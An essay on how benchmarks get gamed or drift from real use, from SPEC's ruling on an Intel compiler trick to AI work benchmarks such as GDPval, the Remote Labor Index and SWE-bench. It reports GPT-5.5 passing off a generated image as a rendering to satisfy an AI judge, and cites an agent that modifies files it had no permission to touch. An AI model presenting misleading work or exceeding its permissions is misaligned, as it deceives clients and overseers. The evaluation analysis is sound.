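In February 2024, the technology press noticed that SPEC had added a warning to a large number of CPU 2017 results from machines with Intel processors and an Intel compiler. The warning concerned xalancbmk, a program that converts XML documents into other formats. In the full ruling, which appears in a result for an xFusion server (SPEC, 2023), SPEC found that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make a transformation with narrow applicability.

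Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that more than 2,600 results were affected, involving compiler versions 2022.0 to 2023.0. "Invalidates" is a little strong, because SPEC kept the results in its database for historical reference and said it would publish no more of them. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* repeats an estimate from Phoronix that the optimisation could raise the integer speed score by 9% and the rate score by about 4%. If the estimates are right, xalancbmk ran about 2.4 times as fast in the speed suite, since each suite has ten programs and 2.4 to the power of a tenth is 1.09, and about 1.5 times as fast in the rate suite. The xFusion server's rate score of 90.5 would have been about 87 without the optimisation.

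A careful reader could have found signs of this in the published results. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares an HPE server with a later Dell server. Both have two 60-core Intel processors with nearly identical core designs, but Dell's run at higher clock speeds, and Dell used a newer compiler without the optimisation. The Dell server was faster on nine of the ten programs and slower on xalancbmk.

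The optimisation settings gave no such clue. For the xFusion server, they were the same for every C++ program and did not mention xalancbmk. SPEC's rules on base scores and full disclosure therefore offered little protection against a trick inside the compiler. Server makers such as xFusion may not have known about the trick either.

The ruling also came late. xFusion tested its server in January 2023, and by the time of the press reports, Intel's newer compiler no longer contained the optimisation. A direct test had been possible from the start, because *The 523.xalancbmk_r Benchmark (June 2016 Development Kit)* (Colp, Amaral and colleagues, 2018) included instructions for making new inputs. SPEC's note doesn't describe the transformation, so outsiders can't use it to judge how many other XML programs might have gained.

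### More programs, more inputs and stricter rules

Madhav and colleagues expect the larger 2026 suites to discourage such tricks through what they call the 1/N rule. If a vendor makes one of n programs g times as fast, the score rises by a factor of g^(1/n).

| Programs in the suite | Rise in score from a tenfold gain on one | Rise in score from a 2.4-fold gain on one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 9% |
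| 12 | 21% | 8% |
| 13 | 19% | 7% |
| 14 | 18% | 6% |

The protection is modest because SPEC scores each of the four suites separately, so each score covers only 12 to 14 of the 52 advertised benchmarks. The floating-point rate suite has shrunk from 13 programs in 2017 to 12.

Giving a program several inputs can help more. If the seven inputs of the network simulator ns-3 all took equally long, a trick that made one of them run ten times as fast would make the whole program 15% faster and raise the score of its 13-program suite by 1%. A trick that worked on all seven would raise the score by 19%. But SPEC distributes every input with the suite, so compiler writers can study all of them. The documentation for each 2026 program also explains how to create new inputs, so any licensed user can run the changed-input test.

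The committee's preference for programs without one dominant loop would have ruled out matrix300. The committee still accepted Stockfish, which spends most of its time evaluating a neural network when run on one of its inputs, so Stockfish's ratios deserve particular attention.

The run rules, which cover the remaining cases, encourage widely applicable optimisations, and SPEC can refuse to publish results that break the rules. SPEC (2020) requires testers to follow the version in force on the day of the test, with a transition period after substantial changes. This lets SPEC respond to a new trick without issuing a new suite.

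The rule that testers may not repair the source code can lead vendors to write optimisations for problems that few real users have. In CPU95, the inefficient loop in swim ran about once every 800 steps, to check that the simulation was still behaving sensibly. In CPU2000 it ran at every step, which McCalpin says no ocean or weather modeller would want. McCalpin, who worked for IBM, would have fixed a customer's program immediately. Because he could not change SPEC's, IBM paid its compiler team to write an optimisation that recognised loops of that form, at far greater expense.

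### Designing processors for the suite

Tuning can also happen over years and without any intent to deceive. Processor designers simulate possible changes to a chip and keep those that make the suite's programs run faster. Their company then publishes the finished chip's score on the suite as evidence that the chip is better, although the designers used the same programs to choose its features.

Suppose designers try 20 changes, each of which speeds up some programs and slows down others, typically by about 5%, but has no average effect on software in general. Averaged over a suite of 14 programs, a change will typically seem to help or hurt by about 1.3%, and the best of the 20 will seem to help by about 2.5%. If the designers keep that one, its whole gain is due to which 14 programs happen to be in the suite. Most real changes do have some general effect, so this would explain only part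 of the gain from a real change. It may have happened in the experiment where a more advanced prefetcher and cache policy helped SPEC's programs but hardly helped the median of 272 others.

A suite can also limit which kinds of machine designers consider. In *Preparing for the Future*, Matsuoka, Domke and colleagues (2022) describe how supercomputing programmers have spent years or decades tuning programs for processors with caches. A radically different machine, such as a quantum computer, needs different algorithms, so its makers can't compete by recompiling the old code. Domain scientists have estimated that reworking a program for a very different kind of chip costs more than $11 million per 100,000 lines. Matsuoka and colleagues conclude that no vendor can justify this expense early in a design, and that reliance on the old programs keeps everyone considering similar machines.

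They also mention anecdotal evidence that vendors optimise the wrong thing when documentation is poor. For example, a laboratory might use a proxy to represent calculations on irregular meshes. If the proxy starts from a regular mesh and converts it, a vendor can speed it up by keeping the mesh regular, but this doesn't speed up the laboratory's real work.

SPEC scores alone can't show how much of the progress carried over to other software, because every score comes from a suite that designers could study. Wang and colleagues' fitted curve has the integer speed score doubling in six months in 1996, while the doubling that ended in October 2020 took 66 months. A new suite is a partial test of whether such gains carry over, because it runs new programs on machines that companies designed with the old suite. But SPEC's members already know those programs, having spent six years preparing the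 2026 edition.

### The case for tuning to a good benchmark

Madhav and colleagues start from computer architect David Patterson's principle that "benchmarks shape a field". On this view, a well-designed benchmark speeds up progress because everyone can compare results fairly and see which ideas work. Tuning for the benchmark is then desirable, as long as it consists of programs that people use.

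Compiler history offers some support. Several companies bought or developed blocking technology because of matrix300, and the technique was useful well beyond that benchmark. Mashey conjectures that SPEC encouraged better compilers, at least compared with the tricks that earlier benchmarks such as Dhrystone inspired. *Suggestions for SPEC 3.0 CPU Performance Evaluation Suite*, a 1991 post, credits the first suite with turning hardware and software designers towards realistic applications. Even Matsuoka and colleagues call their field's proxy programs indispensable to the design of recent supercomputers.

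Preparing a suite can also help users directly. While testing the 2026 programs, SPEC's developers found memory errors in the brain simulator nest and the processor simulator gem5, and sent fixes to both projects.

This evidence is mostly testimony from people who built or used the suites, and nobody can observe how compilers would have developed without SPEC. It still makes a persuasive case that vendors who tune for a real compiler or database will probably help more people than vendors did before 1989, when they competed on string copies in Dhrystone. Patterson's principle also fits the concern about narrow designs, because a benchmark that shapes a field can shape it badly if its programs are a poor sample.

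### How often to replace a suite

SPEC has released CPU suites in 1989, 1992, 1995, 2000, 2006, 2017 and 2026. The gap between releases grew from three years to 11, then fell to nine. MLPerf has rounds about every six months and often changes its tests.

When SPEC announced the 1992 suite, someone complained that they had only just got used to the old one. A SPEC member replied that it was good to change suites every few years to stay ahead of the tuning. But keeping a suite longer lets people compare more machines with it, and companies have to pay for new testing less often.

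ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite* argues that the gap between the 2017 and 2026 editions did little harm, because the 2017 edition had to respond to processors gaining cores instead of clock speed and no shift that large has occurred since. That is fair for hardware, but the software changed. The integer rate programs of 2026 miss in the instruction cache about twice as often as those of 2017, so a designer who relied on the old suite until 2026 probably gave that cache too little weight.

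The two organisations' scoring methods also affect how often they can change their suites. MLCommons can replace one MLPerf test without affecting results on the others. SPEC averages a fixed set of programs, so removing xalancbmk in 2024 would have made every new integer score incomparable with the old ones. SPEC banned the optimisation instead, which kept the scores comparable.

Replacing a suite can introduce new faults. As machines get faster, programs finish too quickly to time accurately, so SPEC has to lengthen their inputs. For the 1989 suite, everyone agreed on the circuit simulator SPICE as a typical floating-point program, but the realistic inputs collected for it were too short. SPEC substituted a longer one without checking it closely. With that input, SPICE did almost entirely integer work, which was quite unlike most people's use of the program.

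### Linking old scores to new ones

The simplest way to link the two suites is to use machines that have scores on both. Suppose three machines scored 20, 30 and 40 on the old suite and 4.2, 5.7 and 8.8 on the new one. The ratios of new to old are 0.21, 0.19 and 0.22, and their geometric mean is 0.206. A machine that scored 50 on the old suite has an estimated score of 10.3 on the new one.

A regression can allow the ratio to depend on the machine:

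log(new score / old score) = β₀ + β₁ log(old score) + β₂ × system factor

The system factor might be the number of cores, for example. Wang and colleagues tested how well each method predicted actual scores on the new suite. An R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

| Change of suite | R², constant ratio | R², regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2000 | 0.782 | 0.889 |
| 2000 to 2006 | 0.697 | 0.738 |
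| 2006 to 2017 | 0.825 | 0.802 |

The regression did better twice and slightly worse the third time. Wang and colleagues chose the constant ratio because it is much simpler, which seems sensible given these figures.

Both methods assume that the relationship among machines from the changeover period also holds for much older or newer ones. Errors can also compound. Converting a 1995 score to the 2017 scale takes three links, and if each is 10% too high, the result is 33% too high. A conversion also carries over any distortion in the old score, such as a large gain on libquantum.

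Running the old suite on the new machine avoids conversion. SPEC requires portable code, so this remains possible for decades, but the result measures only how well the new machine runs old programs.

### Transition rules and signs of age

SPEC has sometimes required companies to report results on both the old and new suites. From April 2000, it accepted a CPU95 result only if the company also submitted a CPU2000 result for the same hardware, and from July it accepted no more CPU95 results. SPEC wanted to fill the new database, and the rule also produced the pairs of scores needed to link the two suites.

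According to SPEC's *Retired Benchmarks*, SPEC retired CPU2000 in February 2007 and CPU2006 in January 2018, each early in the year after its replacement appeared. Results for retired suites stay available, but SPEC accepts no new ones. SPEC did not retire CPU 2017 when it released the successor in May 2026, since SPEC (2026) lists a CPU 2017 result that xFusion measured in June. If SPEC follows the same pattern, it will retire CPU 2017 early in 2027.

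Several signs suggest that a suite is near the end of its useful life:

- **One program's ratios are far above the rest**, as matrix300's and libquantum's were, especially if they jump with a new compiler.
- **Programs finish in seconds.** SPEC required the 1989 programs to run for at least a minute on the reference machine, but typical machines of that year were 10 to 20 times as fast and needed only three to six seconds.
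- **The data fits in ordinary caches.** A program that uses 128 kilobytes runs equally well with a 256-kilobyte cache and a one-megabyte cache, so the larger one looks worthless even if real programs need it.
- **Gains on the suite no longer appear on held-out programs.** This is the most direct sign, but somebody has to keep testing programs outside the suite to see it.
- **People no longer buy machines to run such programs.** After asking colleagues, McCalpin judged that this was definitely true of six of the 14 floating-point programs in CPU2000, although that suite was almost new.

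SPEC's *Retired Products* gives only two reasons for retiring a benchmark: SPEC has released a replacement, or the underlying technology has become obsolete. Evidence of tuning is not one of them, so a suite that shows several signs of tuning can remain official until the committee finishes its replacement.

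## Sampling professional work to test AI systems

Tuning is harder to detect when a benchmark tests how well an AI system does a job instead of how fast a machine runs a program. A compiler writer had to study matrix300 to speed it up, but a language model trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, may learn a benchmark's answers without anyone intending it to.

Professional work also has to be scored differently. Each SPEC program has a known correct output, and the benchmark times how long a machine takes to produce it. MLPerf measures speed at a fixed accuracy. But if the task is to write a report for an insurance company, many different reports could be acceptable, and the score depends on how good the report is. Somebody has to judge that, and another judge might score the same report differently.

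Three suites show the main ways of sampling professional work. Their percentages measure different things, so a system can score high on one and low on another without either score being wrong.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240, of which 10 are public | 500, all public |
| Source | Professionals' own work in 44 occupations | Mostly completed freelance projects | Past issues in 12 Python projects |
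| Grading | Experts compare AI and human work | Evaluators decide whether a client would accept the work | Software tests |
| Earlier top score | 47.6% (October 2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) | 80.9% (February 2026) |
| Latest top score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 95.0% (June 2026) |

### Where the tasks come from

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has the most explicit sampling plan. It began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it selected the occupations with the highest total wages from those that consist mainly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. One task calls for a price quotation from a maker of medical equipment.

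SPEC's committee had no list of the world's programs to sample from, but GDPval could start from official figures for 831 occupations. There is no similar record of everything that, say, accountants do at work, so experts chose which tasks to write up. Other professionals rated the tasks 4.4 out of 5 on average for representativeness. This is good evidence that the individual tasks are typical, but 30 typical tasks can still leave out much of a job.

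GDPval also weights each occupation equally, however many people work in it, so its score is not a share of GDP. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 other occupations and warns that these are not weighted by GDP either.

To build the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) paid freelancers on Upwork for samples of past work. Each sample included the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. The projects took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, with a few long projects raising the mean. Mazeika and colleagues report that completion times match those of a random sample of Upwork jobs.

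The mix of work is less representative. The final projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The designers dropped work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, including back-end programming, and kept a lot of 3D design, video and audio. AI systems are generally better at programming than at video editing, so the index probably understates how much of Upwork's total business they could do.

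SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub issues, which are bug reports and feature requests that users file with software projects. Each task pairs an issue with the code change that resolved it and the tests that came with the change. The original 2023 set contained 2,294 tasks, some of them unfair or impossible. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the target as solving "real-world software issues", but the sample contains only popular open-source Python projects.

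### What adaptation removes

SPEC removes random numbers and clock readings from a program so that it runs the same way everywhere. Designers who turn professional work into a repeatable test similarly have to remove much of what makes the work difficult to delegate to someone unfamiliar with it.

When professional work is turned into test tasks, unclear requests are the first thing lost. Experts judged 89% of GDPval's public tasks to be well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This test resembles the comparison of SPEC's programs with their originals, except that the researchers wrote the vague instructions themselves, and these may not be vague in the same way as real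 managers' requests.

All three suites also leave out interaction with colleagues and clients. The AI system gets one request and submits one answer. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need contact with the client. This makes some work easier, because nobody changes their mind halfway through, but it makes some work harder, because the system can't fix a misread brief after the client complains, as a freelancer usually can.

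In an office, the relevant file may be among hundreds of others, and the answer may depend on a company policy that nobody mentions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the information a task needs. A third suite they review, APEX-Agents, adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects. SWE-bench gives the system a project's whole code, but not the programmers' knowledge of why they wrote it that way.

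The suites' scores also don't reflect the consequences of a mistake. In GDPval, an ugly slide and a dangerous medical error each count as one loss, yet a company might sensibly prefer a system that loses more often but never insults a customer. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's answers on the tasks it had lost, they rated about 3% of those answers catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and roughly another 26% bad.

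Some tasks become easier over time. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval's tasks are set at a date that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

### The grader as part of the measurement

GDPval's graders see the work without labels and say whether they prefer the AI's version, prefer the human's or consider them equal. The labels may not be the only clue, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues count a preference for the AI as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human as 0. They define agreement between two graders as

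agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

averaged over the tasks. Human experts reached 71%. Graders who tossed a coin would reach 50%, so the experts share some standards but often disagree about which piece of work is better.

Agreement between evaluators can look much higher when the AI rarely wins. The three evaluators who judge each Remote Labor Index project agree 94.4% of the time, compared with 71%, but almost all the work they judged was poor. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree on 95% of them, because they would nearly always both reject the work. The 94.4% figure therefore doesn't establish that the evaluators can recognise good work consistently. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex. They recheck every success, which should catch most cases where evaluators were too generous.

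Expert grading is slow. GDPval's experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a task for the first time. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators took 11.4 minutes, which is little time to check a set of architectural drawings.

An AI judge would be much cheaper than human experts. OpenAI's judge agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five points below the experts' agreement with one another, but it did worse when grading capable OpenAI models. It is built on GPT-5, and language models often favour their own answers.

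The evidence from the Remote Labor Index is more worrying. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a judge that opens and inspects files as a client would. The Center's researchers adjusted the judge's threshold so that it accepted older models' work at the same overall rate as humans did, then applied it to two new models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
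|---|---|---|
| Older models, used for adjustment | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But it put Opus 4.8 only 5% ahead of GPT-5.5, while people put it 33% ahead. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its crude 3D model. Catching this requires opening the 3D model in the right program, and current AI systems are weak at operating such programs. Better AI models may therefore produce more work that looks right to an AI judge but wouldn't satisfy a client.

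The newest GDPval results also depend on an AI judge. Brand and Burnham reported that GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of comparisons with human work (60% wins and 14% ties). By September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) was running GPT-6 Astra and its rivals on GDPval tasks. In its version, as Brand and Burnham described it in February, an AI model compares systems with one another on the public tasks. This can show which model is ahead, but not how many of them match a professional.

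### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Software tests may not fully avoid these disputes, even though a change either passes or fails, because the programmers who wrote the tests in SWE-bench were checking only their own solutions.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One task asked for better diagrams of Python code, and its tests tried to import a function named *get_annotation*. The task description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

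On these figures, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the suite, are faulty, and OpenAI calls them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Yet Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0% in June 2026, a score that the testing firm Vals AI confirmed. If that score covers all 500 tasks, Fable 5 solved 475, including at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones, since only 418 are free of the faults OpenAI found. Either it had learned or guessed details that the issues leave out, or the audit overstated the tasks' difficulty.

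OpenAI has direct evidence that models have learned such details. On one task, the tests required a parameter called *edit_only*, which was not clearly specified in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the project had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the essential code change for one task, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash described a task from its identification number.

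This is convincing evidence of contamination, meaning that the models had been trained on test material. GPT-5 had the answers when it questioned the models, but a second model checked whether it had given too much away. It is much less clear how far contamination raised the scores, because a model that remembers a fix might also have been able to work it out, and OpenAI doesn't estimate what the scores would be without contamination. OpenAI also competes with Anthropic, whose models led this benchmark for most of its history, although it included its own model among the contaminated ones.

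SPEC kept its suite after banning the xalancbmk optimisation, whereas OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer suite, SWE-bench Pro, which it no longer recommends. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the top score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a similar audit then judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. A model could still legitimately score above 70%, because some of the broken tasks are too easy, with tests that miss incomplete fixes. OpenAI now favours tasks that programmers write specifically as tests, which should be fairer but are further from work that somebody needed done.

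GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are partly protected against models having trained on their tasks. GDPval's tasks were written privately, but 220 have been public since October 2025, and newer models may have trained on them. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects secret. Its published scores seem to include the ten public projects, because they fit whole numbers of projects out of 240 better than out of 230, but ten projects can't change the scores much.

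### Would the project's maintainers accept the code?

Passing the tests is a proxy for fixing the problem in a way that the project would accept. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared the two directly. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The changes covered 95 tasks from three of the 12 projects.

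The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this noise in the maintainers' judgment, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. For example, if maintainers would accept a model's changes on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

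After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would not have merged about half the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the code or failed to fix the problem.

METR told maintainers to ignore the lack of new tests, which a project would normally require. This favoured the models, but they were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't revise their work after a review. METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. The study also did not measure the gap for Fable 5, which is much newer than any model it tested.

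METR also found less evidence of unfair tests than OpenAI's audit did. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check, it had them review failed changes for 27 tasks, and it found only one case where the tests had rejected acceptable work. OpenAI found that faulty tests were common, but it looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble with. A test can also be unfair without having rejected a good answer from the models METR studied. Both findings are probably right for their own samples, and SWE-bench scores can be too high for some changes and too low for others.

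A newer suite from the software company Cognition scores code changes by whether a maintainer would accept them. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the suite's hardest part. The same model scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Most of that gap could come from harder tasks, so it is weaker evidence about the tests than METR's comparison, which kept the tasks the same.

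### From a score to a claim about use

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026), Freiesleben and Zezulka, two philosophers of science, set out what has to be true before a score supports a wider claim. They write the argument as

M ∧ A → I

where M is the measurement, A the extra assumptions and I the conclusion. Even the modest conclusion that a model will do equally well on new tasks of the same kind needs support. Three assumptions are enough: the test data are independent of the model, they are random draws from the same population as the new tasks, and there are enough of them. Weaker versions will sometimes do.

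SWE-bench Verified is not independent of the models it tests, because models have trained on some of the answers. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are not random samples, because their tasks depend on what experts chose to write and what freelancers agreed to sell. Small samples also make scores imprecise. Fable 5's 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index amounts to 38 of 240 projects, so even with random sampling the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

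Freiesleben and Zezulka developed their account for benchmarks with known right answers, such as labelled photographs. Applying it to professional work requires the further assumption that graders want what a client would want. A claim that AI can do a whole job requires still more assumptions, because it also depends on everything that was removed when the work was adapted for the test.

A company that buys a coding agent to work on its own software will also be using a different version from the one in the benchmark. An agent consists of a model together with tools, instructions and permission to change files, and the software around the model matters a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, scores improved significantly in February 2026 when the research group upgraded that software and the limits on how much text a model could process.

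Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, recommend listing the differences between the tested system and the product, then arguing for each one that the result still holds. One of their examples is an agent that makes the requested change but also modifies files it had no permission to touch. Such a change could pass SWE-bench's tests. They advise, based on experience at Microsoft and not on an experiment, stating the narrowest claim the evidence supports. For Fable 5, that claim would be that one version of the system passed the stored tests for 95% of a set of old Python issues.

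The most useful check would compare scores with measured productivity, as Meta compared DCPerf with its own servers. GDPval's designers offer a calculation instead. An expert asks the model for the work, reviews it and does the job alone if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's time, R the review time, w the share of tasks on which experts prefer the model's work, and H the expert's time without AI. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 minutes, w was 0.39 and H was 404 minutes. T is then 360 minutes, so the expert would work only 1.12 times as fast as without AI, even though the model alone was 90 times as fast as the expert. With the same times and a win rate of 60%, like GPT-5.2 Pro's, the expert would work 1.47 times as fast.

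This is a much better guide to usefulness than raw speed, but it is still a model of how people might work. It assumes that a reviewer always notices bad work, and it ignores the harm from a catastrophic error. The value of H is also doubtful, since Patwardhan and colleagues give a median of 5 hours for the public tasks, while *Joules-to-GDP* gives 2.34 hours for GDPval. If tasks were shorter but took as long to review, the time saved would be much smaller, or zero.

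AI's effect on real productivity has already surprised people who relied on benchmark scores. According to METR, the best models in early 2025 could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks on their own, yet in its experiment from that period, AI slowed experienced open-source developers down. Part of the reason may be that code can pass tests without satisfying maintainers. The experiment is now old, and it tested people working with AI, not AI working alone.

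Newer deployment data show changes in work but don't link them to benchmark scores. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes that OpenAI's Codex project had accepted by June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. However, AI models supplied those time estimates, so this study also has a grader problem. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026, finds shifting demand for freelance work and larger budgets for AI-related projects. The Remote Labor Index samples this same market, but prices, fashions and clients' expectations also affect demand. Neither study compares how much several models with different scores help, as a predictive test would require.

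### The case for sampling paid work

Exam questions have agreed answers and are easy to mark, but few jobs consist of answering them. These suites require spreadsheets, drawings and working code, so they can expose failures that an exam would miss, such as corrupted files, which affected 17.6% of the AI work in the first Remote Labor Index tests. Brand and Burnham expect progress on such benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, though more for isolated tasks than for whole jobs. METR likewise accepts that SWE-bench scores are informative and can help compare models.

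Supporters can also argue that the change in a score matters more than its level, because a rise from 5% to 10% still shows improvement if graders are always a little too strict. But this works only if the error stays about the same, and it did not for the AI judge that was accurate for old models and nearly three times too generous for GPT-5.5. METR found weak evidence of a similar drift, as maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The difference shrank and lost statistical significance when METR counted only models that were the best at their release.

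One advantage of the Remote Labor Index is that people still grade it. Import AI (2026) reported Fable 5's first result, 16.1%, as a rise from 2.5% in under a year. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that this figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. Counting the other 22 as failures would have given 14.6%, still far above every other model's score. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard now lists the model at 15.8%.

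The test conditions changed along with the models. The first systems had an hour and up to $30 per project, while Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, $150, more professional software and a second AI agent to criticise its work. These improvements must explain some of the rise in scores, but probably not most of it, because Opus 4.8 had many of the same advantages, with a budget of $50, and scored about half as much as Fable 5. Brand and Burnham also note that longer time limits and better software were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%. Rerunning a 2025 system under the 2026 conditions would give a better estimate of how much of the progress came from the models.
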